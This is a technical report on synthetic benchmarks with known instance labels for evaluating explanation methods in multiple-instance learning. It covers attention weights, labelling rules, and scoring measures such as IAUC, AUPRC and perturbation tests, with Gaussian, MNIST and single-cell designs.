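# Synthetic benchmarks with known answers for testing explanation methods: Gaussian, MNIST and single-cell designs compared

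## What explanation methods claim and why they need known answers

An explanation method, or attribution method, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the cells of a tissue sample. People use the scores to check that a model relies on sensible evidence, and sometimes to look for evidence that nobody knew about. Both uses depend on the scores being right, but real data rarely come with known answers to check them against. Synthetic benchmarks provide these answers because researchers generate the data using a rule that fixes which parts matter. The researchers then train a model without showing it which parts those are, and check whether the explanation identifies them.

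An instrument measures the proteins in each of several thousand cells from a tumour sample, and a model uses all the measurements to predict whether the patient has an aggressive cancer. *Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) describes a difficulty with such data, which is that the sample mixes healthy and cancerous cells but only the patient has a label. Some models still score the cells. *scMILD*, a model for single-cell data, gives every cell in a sample a number between 0 and 1, which its developers interpret as the cell's importance for the classification. A biologist can sort the cells by that number, study the top hundred and propose that they drive the disease. If the model marked the wrong cells, the biologist cannot tell from the sample, and may find out only after a laboratory has spent months on the hypothesis, if at all.

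### Bags, instances and attention

The tumour sample is a bag, a single data point made of an unordered set of items called instances, which here are cells. Multiple-instance learning (MIL) trains a model on labels for whole bags, without labels for the instances in them. In the classical version, every instance has a hidden yes-or-no label, and the bag is positive if at least one of its instances is. The instances that the rule counts as relevant are called key instances. Digital pathology has the same structure. Software cuts each microscope slide into patches, often more than 10,000, and the model learns from one diagnosis per slide.

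The phrase "instance-level" has two meanings in the literature. In much of machine learning, an instance is a whole data point, such as one loan application, and an instance-level explanation explains one prediction. In this report, an instance is always one element of a bag, and an instance-level explanation ranks the elements in that bag.

*Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) introduced the standard neural model for bags. The model processes a bag of $K$ instances $x_1, \dots, x_K$ in four steps.

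1. A neural network $f$ encodes each instance separately as a short vector, $h_k = f(x_k)$.
2. A second, smaller network turns each vector into a raw score, and a softmax function converts the raw scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

3. The model averages the vectors with those weights, $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$.
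4. A classifier $g$ turns the average into the probability that the bag is positive.

Training fits the matrix $V$, the vector $w$ and the networks $f$ and $g$ together, using only the bag label as the target. The $a_k$ are the attention weights. If a bag holds three cells with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, the softmax gives the first cell a weight of about 0.79 and each of the others about 0.11.

People take these attention weights for an explanation because there is exactly one per instance, they need no extra computation, and the prediction depends on them. Ilse and colleagues hoped that in a positive bag the high weights would fall on the key instances. Older models that classified each instance and then pooled the results gave a label for every instance, but those labels were often wrong. Models that pooled instance vectors first tended to classify bags better but gave no instance-level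 results to interpret. Attention seemed to offer both better bag classification and a way to interpret individual instances. In single-cell work this interpretation has become routine. *Incorporating hierarchical information into multiple instance learning for patient phenotype prediction*, for example, treats patients as bags and the weights as the relative importance of their cells.

A little algebra shows where this can go wrong. Suppose the final classifier is linear, so that its score before conversion to a probability is $b + u^\top z$. Substituting the weighted average gives

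$$b + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \,(u^\top h_k).$$

Each instance adds the product of its weight and the term $u^\top h_k$ to the score. A cell with a weight of 0.79 therefore adds nothing if $u^\top h_k$ is zero. If the term is negative, the cell counts against the diagnosis, but the weight doesn't show this because it can never be negative. In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022) distinguish the question of which instances matter from the question of which class each one supports, and attention weights can be used to answer only the first.

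The attention weights may not show even that, because the encoder $f$ can learn to give tumour cells a distinctive vector while all the weights stay equal, and the classifier can then detect the difference from the plain average. Ilse and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that attention would learn only the mean. Since training checks only the bag label, a model with equal weights and a model with sharply focused ones can fit the labels equally well.

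### Other ways to score an instance

Attention is part of one type of model. Most other explanation methods take a trained model and either probe it from outside or trace its output backwards.

The simplest probes work because a MIL model accepts bags of any size. Early and colleagues describe two of them. Single passes each instance through the model alone and uses the prediction as that instance's score, while One Removed deletes one instance from the full bag and records how far the prediction falls. Both treat instances as independent, so when a label depends on two cell types occurring together, a cell of either type may look unimportant by itself.

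Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when the input features change slightly. For each feature, integrated gradients averages that slope along a straight path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's two values. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs. The user chooses the baseline, and this choice can alter how the features rank.

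Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, until every instance holds a share. Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, adapted it to bags. A neuron $i$ in layer $l$ receives

$$r_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j^{(l+1)},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above. Each neuron thus divides its relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the shares can be negative.

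Surrogate methods fit a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single input. The two best-known, LIME and SHAP, were made for ordinary inputs such as images and tables. To apply them to bags, Early and colleagues sample many subsets of the instances, run the model on each subset, and fit a weighted linear regression with one coefficient per instance, which is that instance's score. LIME and SHAP differ in how they weight the subsets. SHAP's weights make the coefficients approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

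These procedures measure different quantities, so their scores can differ without any of them being wrong. For example, if a bag contains ten tumour cells and the model predicts "cancer" whenever there is at least one, Single gives each tumour cell a score near 1. One Removed gives each a score near 0, because deleting one still leaves nine.

### Why experts and rival methods cannot settle it

Researchers usually check an explanation by showing it to an expert. In pathology, they overlay the scores on the slide as a coloured heatmap, and a pathologist judges whether the bright regions make sense. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) points out that these heatmaps are widely used although hardly anyone has tested their validity. It also warns of confirmation bias, where people interpret a heatmap to fit what they already expect, whether or not it reflects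 the model.

Even a careful and unbiased expert can report only what a human would use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes two properties that this check conflates. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people who know the domain, and faithful if it identifies what the model actually uses. If a model has wrongly learned to rely on a staining difference between two hospitals, a faithful heatmap would highlight the stain and look absurd to a pathologist, while an unfaithful one might highlight the tumour and pass inspection. Comparing scores with regions that annotators marked by hand has the same defect, and *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) accordingly classifies such comparisons as tests of plausibility.

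For some tasks, no expert could supply the annotation. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues list several tasks, including predicting certain gene alterations, that models perform from slides but pathologists cannot do reliably because the visible signs are not known. An explanation would be most valuable in these cases, since it might reveal the signs. *A multimodal dataset for precision oncology in head and neck cancer* uses attention to mark the tissue tiles that contribute most to each slide's label, but reports no accuracy for the marking because there are no importance scores for tiles to check it against.

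Another check is to run several methods and see whether they agree, but often they do not. Hense and colleagues show heatmaps for one head and neck tumour that a model had wrongly classified as negative for human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP map shows evidence for the virus along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside, which would explain the mistake. The maps from attention and from Single neither explain the mistake nor highlight the same regions. The LRP explanation is more satisfying, and a pathologist did find a higher density of lymphocytes at the border, which is a known but not universal feature of HPV infection. This is encouraging, but it is again a judgement of plausibility.

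Practitioners often see explanation methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One recalled a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. In a separate online study, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which to rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either fell back on an arbitrary habit, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

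Some of these conflicts are artefacts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends checking that two methods explain the same output with comparable baselines, and that each has run long enough to be numerically accurate, before calling the difference real. Some differences will remain after these checks. The same work cites a theoretical result that no attribution method can satisfy linearity (the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations), completeness (the scores add up to the output being explained) and a faithfulness-style criterion all at once. Every method therefore lacks at least one of these properties, and comparing methods cannot show which one matters for a given tumour. Agreement between two methods would not prove much either, since they can share a flaw.

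### The dispute over attention in language models

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models in which a recurrent network encodes the text word by word in both directions and attention takes a weighted average of the results. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

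Jain and Wallace found neither consistently. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores, the word-level version of One Removed. They then replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed. In one negative review, the model had put much of its attention on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", left the output unchanged at 0.01. A reader who saw only one of the two heatmaps would get an explanation that the other contradicts.

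Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replacement test. The component that computes a model's attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, so replacing the weights by hand breaks the link under study. The search for replacement weights was also loosely constrained, because the output for a review is a single number and an average review has 179 words whose weights can be adjusted to reproduce it. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which is not false just because another exists.

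They backed this with experiments. Forcing the weights to be equal barely hurt performance on two news datasets, so attention contributed little there, and as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They next trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This succeeded, which partly supports Jain and Wallace's point, though on most of the datasets the weights could not differ from the originals as much as the earlier search had suggested. The most informative experiment put the weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its context. For detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, that network's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) was 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with the imitator's. The original weights evidently carried information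 about which words matter. On a second hospital task, concerning anaemia, the imitator's weights worked as well as the original ones.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored the encoder and tested whether attention weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. To do this, they set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed. In their main model, deleting the most heavily weighted sentence usually had more effect than deleting a random one, but in 84 to 90 percent of the test documents, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the class. They suspected that this was because documents repeat information. A question about sport, for example, tends to mention sport in more than one sentence. They also deleted items in ranked order until the class changed.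 For ten of their 16 models with encoders, ranking by gradient required fewer deletions than ranking by attention in more than half of the documents. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

These results do not contradict one another, but the dispute remained unresolved because each group had to measure attention against a stand-in for the truth. Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not regard gradients and leave-one-out scores as ground truth. Serrano and Smith's gold standard would have been the smallest set of weights whose removal flips the decision, but finding it means searching a number of subsets that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that earlier work had left largely unanswered the central question of whether high weights lead the model to its prediction. *Order in the Court* (2021) relays a challenge from other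 researchers, who asked why anyone should worry about attention when dedicated importance measures exist, but those measures also lack known answers to check them against. In 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested.

Haab and colleagues attribute the impasse to the difficulty of establishing how important each word is in real text. If "waste" in the film review did carry the sentiment and "was" carried none, the first heatmap would be right and the second wrong. If the alternative weights had instead highlighted another word that also carries the sentiment, they would be a second correct answer, not evidence against attention. The replacement test cannot distinguish these cases unless the true importance of each word is known.

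Another reason to test attention directly on bags is that the language results may depend on the encoder. Jain and Wallace also tried a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, and on the film reviews the correlation with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent encoder had weakened the correlation because it mixes information from the whole text into the vector for every word, so a weight on "waste" also reflects other words. The model of Ilse and colleagues encodes each instance separately, so attention might do better on cells than it did on sentences. Only data with known instance labels can show whether it does.

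### Building the answer into the data

Constructing the bags provides known answers. A builder starts with instances whose types are known, fills bags with them, and computes each bag's label from the types by a fixed rule. The model is trained on the instances and the bag labels. The builder withholds the instance labels during training, then uses them to score the explanation. Checking whether the model marked the right cells is then a classification problem with a numerical result, and the builder can repeat the experiment on a hundred trained models to see how often the marking fails. The test is still incomplete, because the rule fixes which instances determine the label, but a trained model may have learned another way to predict it.

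Haab and colleagues ran such a test with instances from three sources. In the Gaussian design, each instance is four random numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a different centre for each type, so the builder knows the exact probability of everything in the bag. The MNIST design uses 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from a standard public collection, and certain digits count as relevant. The single-cell design uses real cells from breast tumours, each described by measurements of 27 proteins. The cell types come from an earlier study that sorted the cells into groups.

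## How the bags, hidden labels and scores are built

Haab and colleagues build bags from vectors, digit images and cells in the same way, with each type of instance forming a population. Other benchmarks for bags use different sampling and scoring methods, and changing the scoring method can turn a perfect result into one below chance.

An example bag holds six digit images: two 8s, a 9, a 0, a 1 and a 4. The 8s form population 1, the 9 forms population 2, and the other digits form population 0, which doesn't affect the label. Haab and colleagues use 3s and 9s as their relevant digits, but this example uses 8s and 9s so that the same bag also works for a four-class rule that Early and colleagues proposed.

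### Labelling rules

Write $y_m$ for the hidden label of instance $m$. In standard MIL it is 0 or 1, and a bag of $M$ instances has the label

$$Y_{\text{OR}} = \min\Big(1, \sum_{m=1}^{M} y_m\Big).$$

The sum counts the key instances and the minimum caps the count at one, so a single key instance makes the bag positive. This is a logical OR over the instances. Only one population is relevant under this rule, so 9s and 4s are both irrelevant.

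Haab and colleagues add two rules for three populations, with $y_m$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. Let $A$ be 1 if the bag contains at least one instance of population 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $B$ be the same for population 2. Then

$$Y_{\text{AND}} = AB, \qquad Y_{\text{XOR}} = A + B - 2AB.$$

An AND bag is positive if it contains both populations, and an XOR ("exclusive or") bag is positive if it contains exactly one of them.

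Tumour biology motivates both rules. Two communities of cancer cells can support each other's growth, so that the disease progresses faster when both are present. This corresponds to AND, with healthy cells as population 0. Two communities can also evolve side by side but do worse together, for instance because the tumour responds better to a drug when it contains both. Haab and colleagues model that case with XOR. The rules are analogies that simplify the biology a lot, since one cell of each kind is enough to set the label, whereas a real prognosis would presumably depend on how many there are.

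Early and colleagues sort bags into four classes: those with an 8 but no 9 (class 1), those with a 9 but no 8 (class 2), those with both digits (class 3) and those with neither (class 0). In the same notation, the class is

$$c = A + 2B.$$

The six-image bag has $A = B = 1$, so its label is 1 under OR, 1 under AND and 0 under XOR, and it belongs to class 3 under the four-class rule. The four-class label is the most informative because it determines both $A$ and $B$, and therefore the other three labels. A model trained on AND labels gets less information, because a negative label could mean that the bag lacks 8s, 9s or both.

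The rules also differ in how adding an instance affects the label. If a bag contains 8s but no 9s, adding a 9 leaves the OR label at 1, raises the AND label from 0 to 1 and lowers the XOR label from 1 to 0. So under XOR the same image can count for a positive label in one bag and against it in another, which makes it harder to define a correct explanation.

### Sampling the bags

Every bag in the study by Haab and colleagues has 250 instances. For OR, each instance has an equal chance of coming from the key population or from population 0, so a bag holds about 125 key instances. For AND and XOR, each instance comes from population 0 with probability 0.4 and from populations 1 and 2 with probability 0.3 each, so a bag holds about 100, 75 and 75 instances from the three populations.

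If the bags were drawn exactly as described, practically all of them would have the same label under each rule. An OR bag is negative only if all 250 draws miss the key population, which has a probability of $0.5^{250}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-76}$. An AND bag is negative if it lacks at least one of the relevant populations, which has a probability of roughly $2 \times 0.7^{250}$, or $4 \times 10^{-39}$. Under XOR, positive bags are as rare as negative AND bags, because practically every bag contains both populations. Haab and colleagues must have sampled the missing class in some other way, but they do not describe how or link any code.

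This matters a good deal for AND but hardly at all for OR, where a negative bag can contain only population 0. If every negative AND bag lacked 9s, a model could reach perfect accuracy by detecting 9s and ignoring 8s. An explanation that correctly reported this would score worse against an answer key that lists the 8s as important. Including some negative bags without 8s and some without 9s would prevent that shortcut.

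The proportions can also reveal the label. If a builder drops population 2 from an AND bag and rescales the other two, the share of population 0 rises from 40 to 57 percent, and a model could recognise the negative bags by their larger share of irrelevant instances. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark has to make these choices again, and may get different results from the original for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

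Hense and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling in two stages. For each bag, they first choose which digits it may contain, including each of the ten with a probability of one half. They then draw 30 images of the included digits. About half of the bags cannot contain 8s and about half cannot contain 9s, so each of the four classes gets roughly a quarter of the bags. Early and colleagues balance the classes directly, with an average of 625 training bags in each. Their training bags use only images from MNIST's training set, and their test bags use only images from its test set, so a model can't do well on the test bags by memorising particular 8s.

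A bag's witness rate is the share of its instances that are key. In the six-image bag, the rate is one third under OR, where only the 8s are key, and one half if the 9 also counts. In the bags of Haab and colleagues, it is about 50 percent for positive OR bags and 60 percent for positive AND bags. Early and colleagues report lower averages of 8 percent for their four-class digit bags, 15 percent for photographs cut into segments, and 27 percent for images of colon tissue cut into patches. Their digit bags hold about 30 images, so on average two or three images per bag are key.

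A low witness rate makes key instances harder to find, but at a high rate One Removed measures almost no effect, because deleting one of 125 key instances does not change an OR label.

Bag size also varies. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), which reuses the digit tasks of Hense and colleagues, uses bags of 10 to 20 images. Haab and colleagues say their results were quite robust to changes in bag size and proportions, except when bags were very small or some population made up an extremely small share. They give no figures, so it is hard to say whether bags of 30 images with a witness rate of 8 percent would count as extreme. Many real problems are more extreme than that, such as a tissue slide where a small metastasis covers a few dozen of 10,000 patches.

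### Training without the hidden labels

The builder has to withhold the hidden labels both during training and when choosing among trained models. Haab and colleagues rank their models by how well they classify the bags of a validation set, and Hense and colleagues keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Both methods need only bag labels. A biologist with real tumour samples is similarly limited, able to check whether a model predicts the diagnosis but not whether it marks the right cells. If a builder picked the models whose explanations scored best, the benchmark would overstate how good an explanation the biologist can expect.

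The same caution applies to the explanation method's settings. Early and colleagues developed MILLI, a surrogate method with two settings that control which subsets of a bag it samples. They searched over these settings and chose the best-performing pair for each main dataset. A user without instance labels could do the same only with a performance measure that does not need them.

### What counts as a key instance

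For OR, the hidden labels can be used directly as the correct answers, because a single 8 makes a bag positive and no other digit does. Finding the instances that make a bag positive is an established task, usually called key instance detection. *milearn* (2025), a Python package for multiple-instance learning, includes synthetic tests of this task because explicitly defined key instances allow a direct check of whether a model finds them.

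The AND rule has no such obvious key instance. The six-image bag is labelled 1 because it contains two 8s and a 9. If a key instance must make a bag positive by itself, this bag has none, because the rule requires both digits. If it is one whose removal changes the label, only the 9 qualifies, because removing one 8 leaves the other. If it is any member of a population that the rule refers to, all three images qualify. Each definition is reasonable, but each would give the same explanation a different score.

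Haab and colleagues choose the last definition for both AND and XOR. Populations 1 and 2 are key, and population 0 is not, because it never affects the label. They acknowledge that importance has no canonical definition under these rules and present theirs as a proposal. It is simple, and it puts both collaborating communities on the list of cells to study, as a biologist would want. But it treats all relevant instances as equally important, including the 75th member of a population when one would be enough.

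They also score explanations only in bags with a positive label. Under XOR, the six-image bag is negative, so it would be used to train the model but not to score explanations.

### Signed evidence

A key-instance label records that an instance matters, but not whether it supports or refutes a class. Early and colleagues require an explanation method to provide both. Given a bag $X$, a trained model $F$ and a class $c$, the method must return a number $\phi_i$ for each instance, which is positive if the instance supports the class and negative if it refutes it. The more the instance matters, the larger the absolute value. Under OR, every key instance supports the positive class, so a reader who knows which instances matter also knows what they support. When a bag contains both 8s and 9s, knowing which instances matter is not enough to determine what each one supports.

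Hense and colleagues turn this into a definition of the truth that an explanation should recover. They assume an evidence function $\mathcal{E}$ that gives each instance $x_k$, in a bag $X$ with label $y$, a real number

$$\epsilon_k = \mathcal{E}(X, y, x_k).$$

The evidence function has three properties:

- **Context sensitivity.** The score of an instance may depend on the other instances in the bag.
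- **Positive and negative evidence.** A positive score means that the instance has a positive impact on the label, a negative score means that it has a negative impact, and zero means that it is irrelevant.
- **Ordering.** Among supporting instances, a higher score means more support. Among refuting instances, a lower score means a stronger effect against the label.

The two definitions look alike, but the score $\phi_i$ depends on the model $F$, while $\epsilon_k$ depends on the true label $y$ and not on any model. A benchmark compares $\phi_i$ with $\epsilon_k$, which is fair only if the model has learned the task the way the benchmark's builder intended.

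For the digit bags, Hense and colleagues label each image separately for each class, with +1 for support, −1 for refutation and 0 for irrelevance. Under the four-class rule, an 8 supports classes 1 and 3 and refutes classes 0 and 2, and a 9 supports classes 2 and 3 and refutes classes 0 and 1. The six images have the following hidden labels. The last column gives attention weights that a trained model might assign.

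| Image | OR | AND and XOR | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 (key) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 (key) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0 | 2 (key) | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the bag's true class, class 3, the signed labels agree with the key-instance labels for AND. The signed labels add information in the columns for classes 1 and 2. This bag does not belong to class 1 because it contains the 9, so an explanation for class 1 should give the 9 a negative score.

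The evidence scores in this table do not depend on context, since an 8 supports class 1 whatever else the bag contains. Context matters in Adjacent Pairs, another task from the same researchers, where a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The six-image bag is positive because it contains a 0 and a 1, which each score +1 for the positive class. The 4 scores 0 because the bag contains no 3. Adding a 3 would make the same image of a 4 positive evidence.

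Assigning signed labels also takes some judgement. In a third task, Pos-Neg, a bag is positive if it contains more different digits from the group 4, 6 and 8 than from the group 5, 7 and 9. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* points out that a single witness is not enough to settle the label, because the two groups must be compared. The six-image bag has two different digits from the first group and one from the second, so it is positive. The second 8 does not change this count, but it has the same score of +1 as the first.

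Because these tasks use only three values, they can test the first two properties but hardly test the third. All supporting instances tie at +1, so ranking one above another doesn't change a method's score.

### Scoring the explanation

Attention weights sum to one over the bag, so they are poorly suited to the simplest way of grading an explanation, which is to mark every instance above a threshold as key and count the correct marks. If a model spread its attention evenly over 125 key instances and gave none to the rest, each key instance would have a weight of 0.008. A threshold of 0.5 would miss them all, and accuracy would be 50 percent even though the explanation had no errors. No weight reaches 0.5 in the six-image bag either. A lower threshold would help, but tuning it takes instance labels, which a real user doesn't have.

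Accuracy also depends heavily on the witness rate. If 8 percent of the instances are key, a method that marks none of them is right 92 percent of the time. The F1 score avoids this flaw but still needs a threshold. Haab and colleagues reject both measures for attention because we shouldn't expect attention weights to behave like calibrated probabilities. They instead require that some threshold would separate the key instances from the rest.

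They measure this with the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. They call it IAUC, for the AUC of importance attribution, so that nobody confuses it with the AUC for classifying bags. An equivalent definition is easier to compute by hand. Let $P$ be the set of key instances, $N$ the set of other instances and $s$ the explanation score. Then

$$\text{IAUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_n] \Big).$$

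The IAUC is the share of pairs, each made of one key and one non-key instance, in which the key instance has the higher score. Ties count as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and equal scores for all instances give 0.5. Under AND, the six-image bag has three key images and three others, which makes nine pairs. The key image has the higher attention weight in all nine, so the IAUC is 1. Under OR, the 9 is not key, which leaves two key images, both 8s, and eight pairs. The 9 has a higher weight than both 8s, so the same weights rank only six of the eight pairs correctly and the IAUC is 0.75.

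Early and colleagues use a measure from the evaluation of search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG@n. It sorts the instances by their score for a class and looks at the first $n$:

$$\text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{rel}(i) / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}.$$

Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if the instance in position $i$ supports the class, −1 if it refutes the class and 0 otherwise. The logarithm gives early positions more weight, which suits a biologist who will study only the top of the list. In the six-image bag, two images support class 1, so $n = 2$. Attention ranks the 9 first and an 8 second, which gives a score of $(-1 + 0.63)/(1 + 0.63) = -0.23$. For class 3, with $n = 3$, the same ranking gets a perfect score of 1.

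Hense and colleagues use precision and recall. At each position in the ranking, precision is the share of instances so far that are targets, and recall is the share of all targets found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is high when the targets come early. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each target's position. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, call the area for supporting instances AUPRC⁺. For class 1, the two 8s are in positions 2 and 3 of the attention ranking, where precision is 1/2 and 2/3, so AUPRC⁺ is 0.58.

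The two-sided version also checks the bottom of the ranking. It reverses the scores and measures how early the refuting instances then appear:

$$\text{AUPRC-2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \text{AUPRC}(e_{\text{pos}}, s) + \text{AUPRC}(e_{\text{neg}}, -s) \Big).$$

The targets $e_{\text{pos}}$ are the instances with an evidence score of +1, and the targets $e_{\text{neg}}$ are those with −1. For implementation, it is better to take the targets from Chraki and colleagues, who call the measure AUPRC^±, because the formula Hense and colleagues print for $e_{\text{pos}}$ has a minimum where it needs a maximum. Read literally, that formula would set every supporting instance to zero.

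For class 1, the only refuting image is the 9. It has the highest attention weight, so it comes last in the reversed ranking, where the precision is 1/6. AUPRC-2 is the average of 0.58 and 0.17, or 0.38. If the six images were in random order, the average would be 0.47. The weights that reached a perfect IAUC under AND are therefore worse than chance at identifying the images that support or refute class 1.

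The two results are consistent because IAUC measures whether the relevant images stand out from the irrelevant ones, which they do, while AUPRC-2 measures whether supporting images rank first, irrelevant ones next and refuting ones last. Attention weights can't be negative, so a refuting image with a high weight ranks at the top with the supporting ones, and images with low weights rank at the bottom, where the refuting ones should be. For class 2 the same weights score 0.66 because the supporting image is the 9, which happens to rank first. The attention ranking is the same for every class but the correct ranking changes, so attention can't do well on both classes.

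The second half of AUPRC-2 is undefined for class 3 because no image in the bag refutes that class. The measure covers both directions only when a bag contains evidence both for and against a class, so an average over many bags and classes depends on how the programmer handles cases where one or both are missing.

Chraki and colleagues deal with the sign problem by training a second set of attention weights to represent evidence against the prediction. They use this set for the refuting half of AUPRC^±, while plain attention has to use one ranking for both halves. That advantage is legitimate when comparing how useful the methods' explanations are. But a higher AUPRC^± does not necessarily mean that the ordinary attention is better, and AUPRC⁺ is the fairer measure of that.

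### Chance levels

The chance level of IAUC is 0.5 on every task, whatever the witness rate. The other measures have no fixed chance level. For NDCG@n, the average score of a random ordering is the number of supporting instances minus the number of refuting ones, all divided by the number of instances in the bag. In the six-image bag, that is 1/6 for class 1 and 1/2 for class 3. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the chance level in a large bag is about the share of instances that are targets. It is higher in a small bag, because a target sometimes lands near the top by luck. With one target among six images, random orderings average 0.41, although the share of targets is 0.17.

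Hense and colleagues measured the chance level of AUPRC-2 by giving every instance a random score. Chance was 0.31 for the four-class task, 0.42 for Pos-Neg and 0.54 for Adjacent Pairs. A score of 0.5 would be well above chance on the four-class task but slightly below it on Adjacent Pairs, so comparing raw scores between tasks, or between studies with different bag sizes, can easily mislead.

IAUC has the opposite weakness, because it counts all pairs equally and can be high even when the top of the list is poor. Suppose a bag has 10 key instances and 990 others, and a method ranks 50 irrelevant instances first, then all 10 key ones. The IAUC is about 0.95, but a biologist who studies the first 50 cells finds no key ones. This matters less for the bags of Haab and colleagues than it would for a tissue slide, because at least half of the instances in their typical positive OR or AND bag are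 key.

### The perturbation test

All of these scores need instance labels, which most real data lack. The usual substitute is a perturbation test, which removes instances in order of their explanation score and records how the model's prediction changes. If the explanation correctly identifies the instances the model relies on, the prediction should fall quickly.

Early and colleagues measure the average fall. For a bag of $k$ instances, let $X^{(i)}$ be what remains after the removal of the $i$ highest-ranked ones. Then

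$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \Big( F_c(X) - F_c(X^{(i)}) \Big),$$

where $F_c$ is the model's output for class $c$. They then subtract the average result for ten random orderings and call the difference AOPC-R. Hense and colleagues measure the average height of the prediction curve, so in their version a lower value is better. They remove one percent of the instances at a time, which keeps the test affordable for slides with thousands of patches. The version that removes single instances takes 319 runs of the model for one bag of 30, counting the random orderings, and Early and colleagues found it infeasible for tissue images with an average of 264 patches.

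Suppose a model has learned the AND rule perfectly and outputs 1 for the six-image bag. Removing images in order of attention takes out the 9 first. The output immediately drops to 0 and stays there, so AOPC is 1, the best possible value. An explanation that ranked the two 8s ahead of the 9 would score 0.8, because the output stays at 1 after the first 8 is removed. IAUC is 1 for both rankings. The perturbation test thus reflects that the bag has a spare 8 but no spare 9, which the key-instance labels don't record. Random orderings average an AOPC of 0.62 for this bag, so the attention ranking's AOPC-R is 0.38.

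The perturbation test compares the explanation with the model's own behaviour rather than with the hidden labels, so it measures faithfulness. If a model has learned a shortcut, an explanation that reveals the shortcut will do well on the perturbation test and badly against the hidden labels. Hense and colleagues use the perturbation test on tissue slides, where the true evidence is unknown, mainly to check the ordering property that their three-valued digit labels can't test. However, the model has to process bags with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

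The two kinds of test can disagree even for a perfect model. Under XOR, the six-image bag has label 0 because the 8s and the 9 cancel out. Removing the 9 first and the 8s last overturns that prediction immediately and keeps it overturned for as long as possible, because the bag then contains 8s but no 9. This ordering gets a perfect AOPC of 1, but its IAUC is only 0.33 when both populations count as key instances, because the 8s come after all the irrelevant digits. The attention weights get an IAUC of 1 but an AOPC of 0.4. Positive XOR bags don't have this conflict, because they contain only one of the two populations and every key instance supports the label. Haab and colleagues score only positive bags, so their XOR results avoid the problem but don't show whether attention can explain why two populations cancel.

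## Gaussian designs

Gaussian vectors are the least realistic of the three sources of instances, but the only one with an exact formula for how likely each instance is under each population. A benchmark builder can use that formula to calculate the best score any explanation could get, and then judge trained models against that score instead of a perfect 1.

### The bags of Haab and colleagues

Haab and colleagues describe each instance by four numbers, drawn independently from normal distributions with a variance of 1. The three populations differ only in their means:

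$$\mu_0 = (0,0,0,0), \qquad \mu_1 = (1,1,1,1), \qquad \mu_2 = (-1,1,1,1).$$

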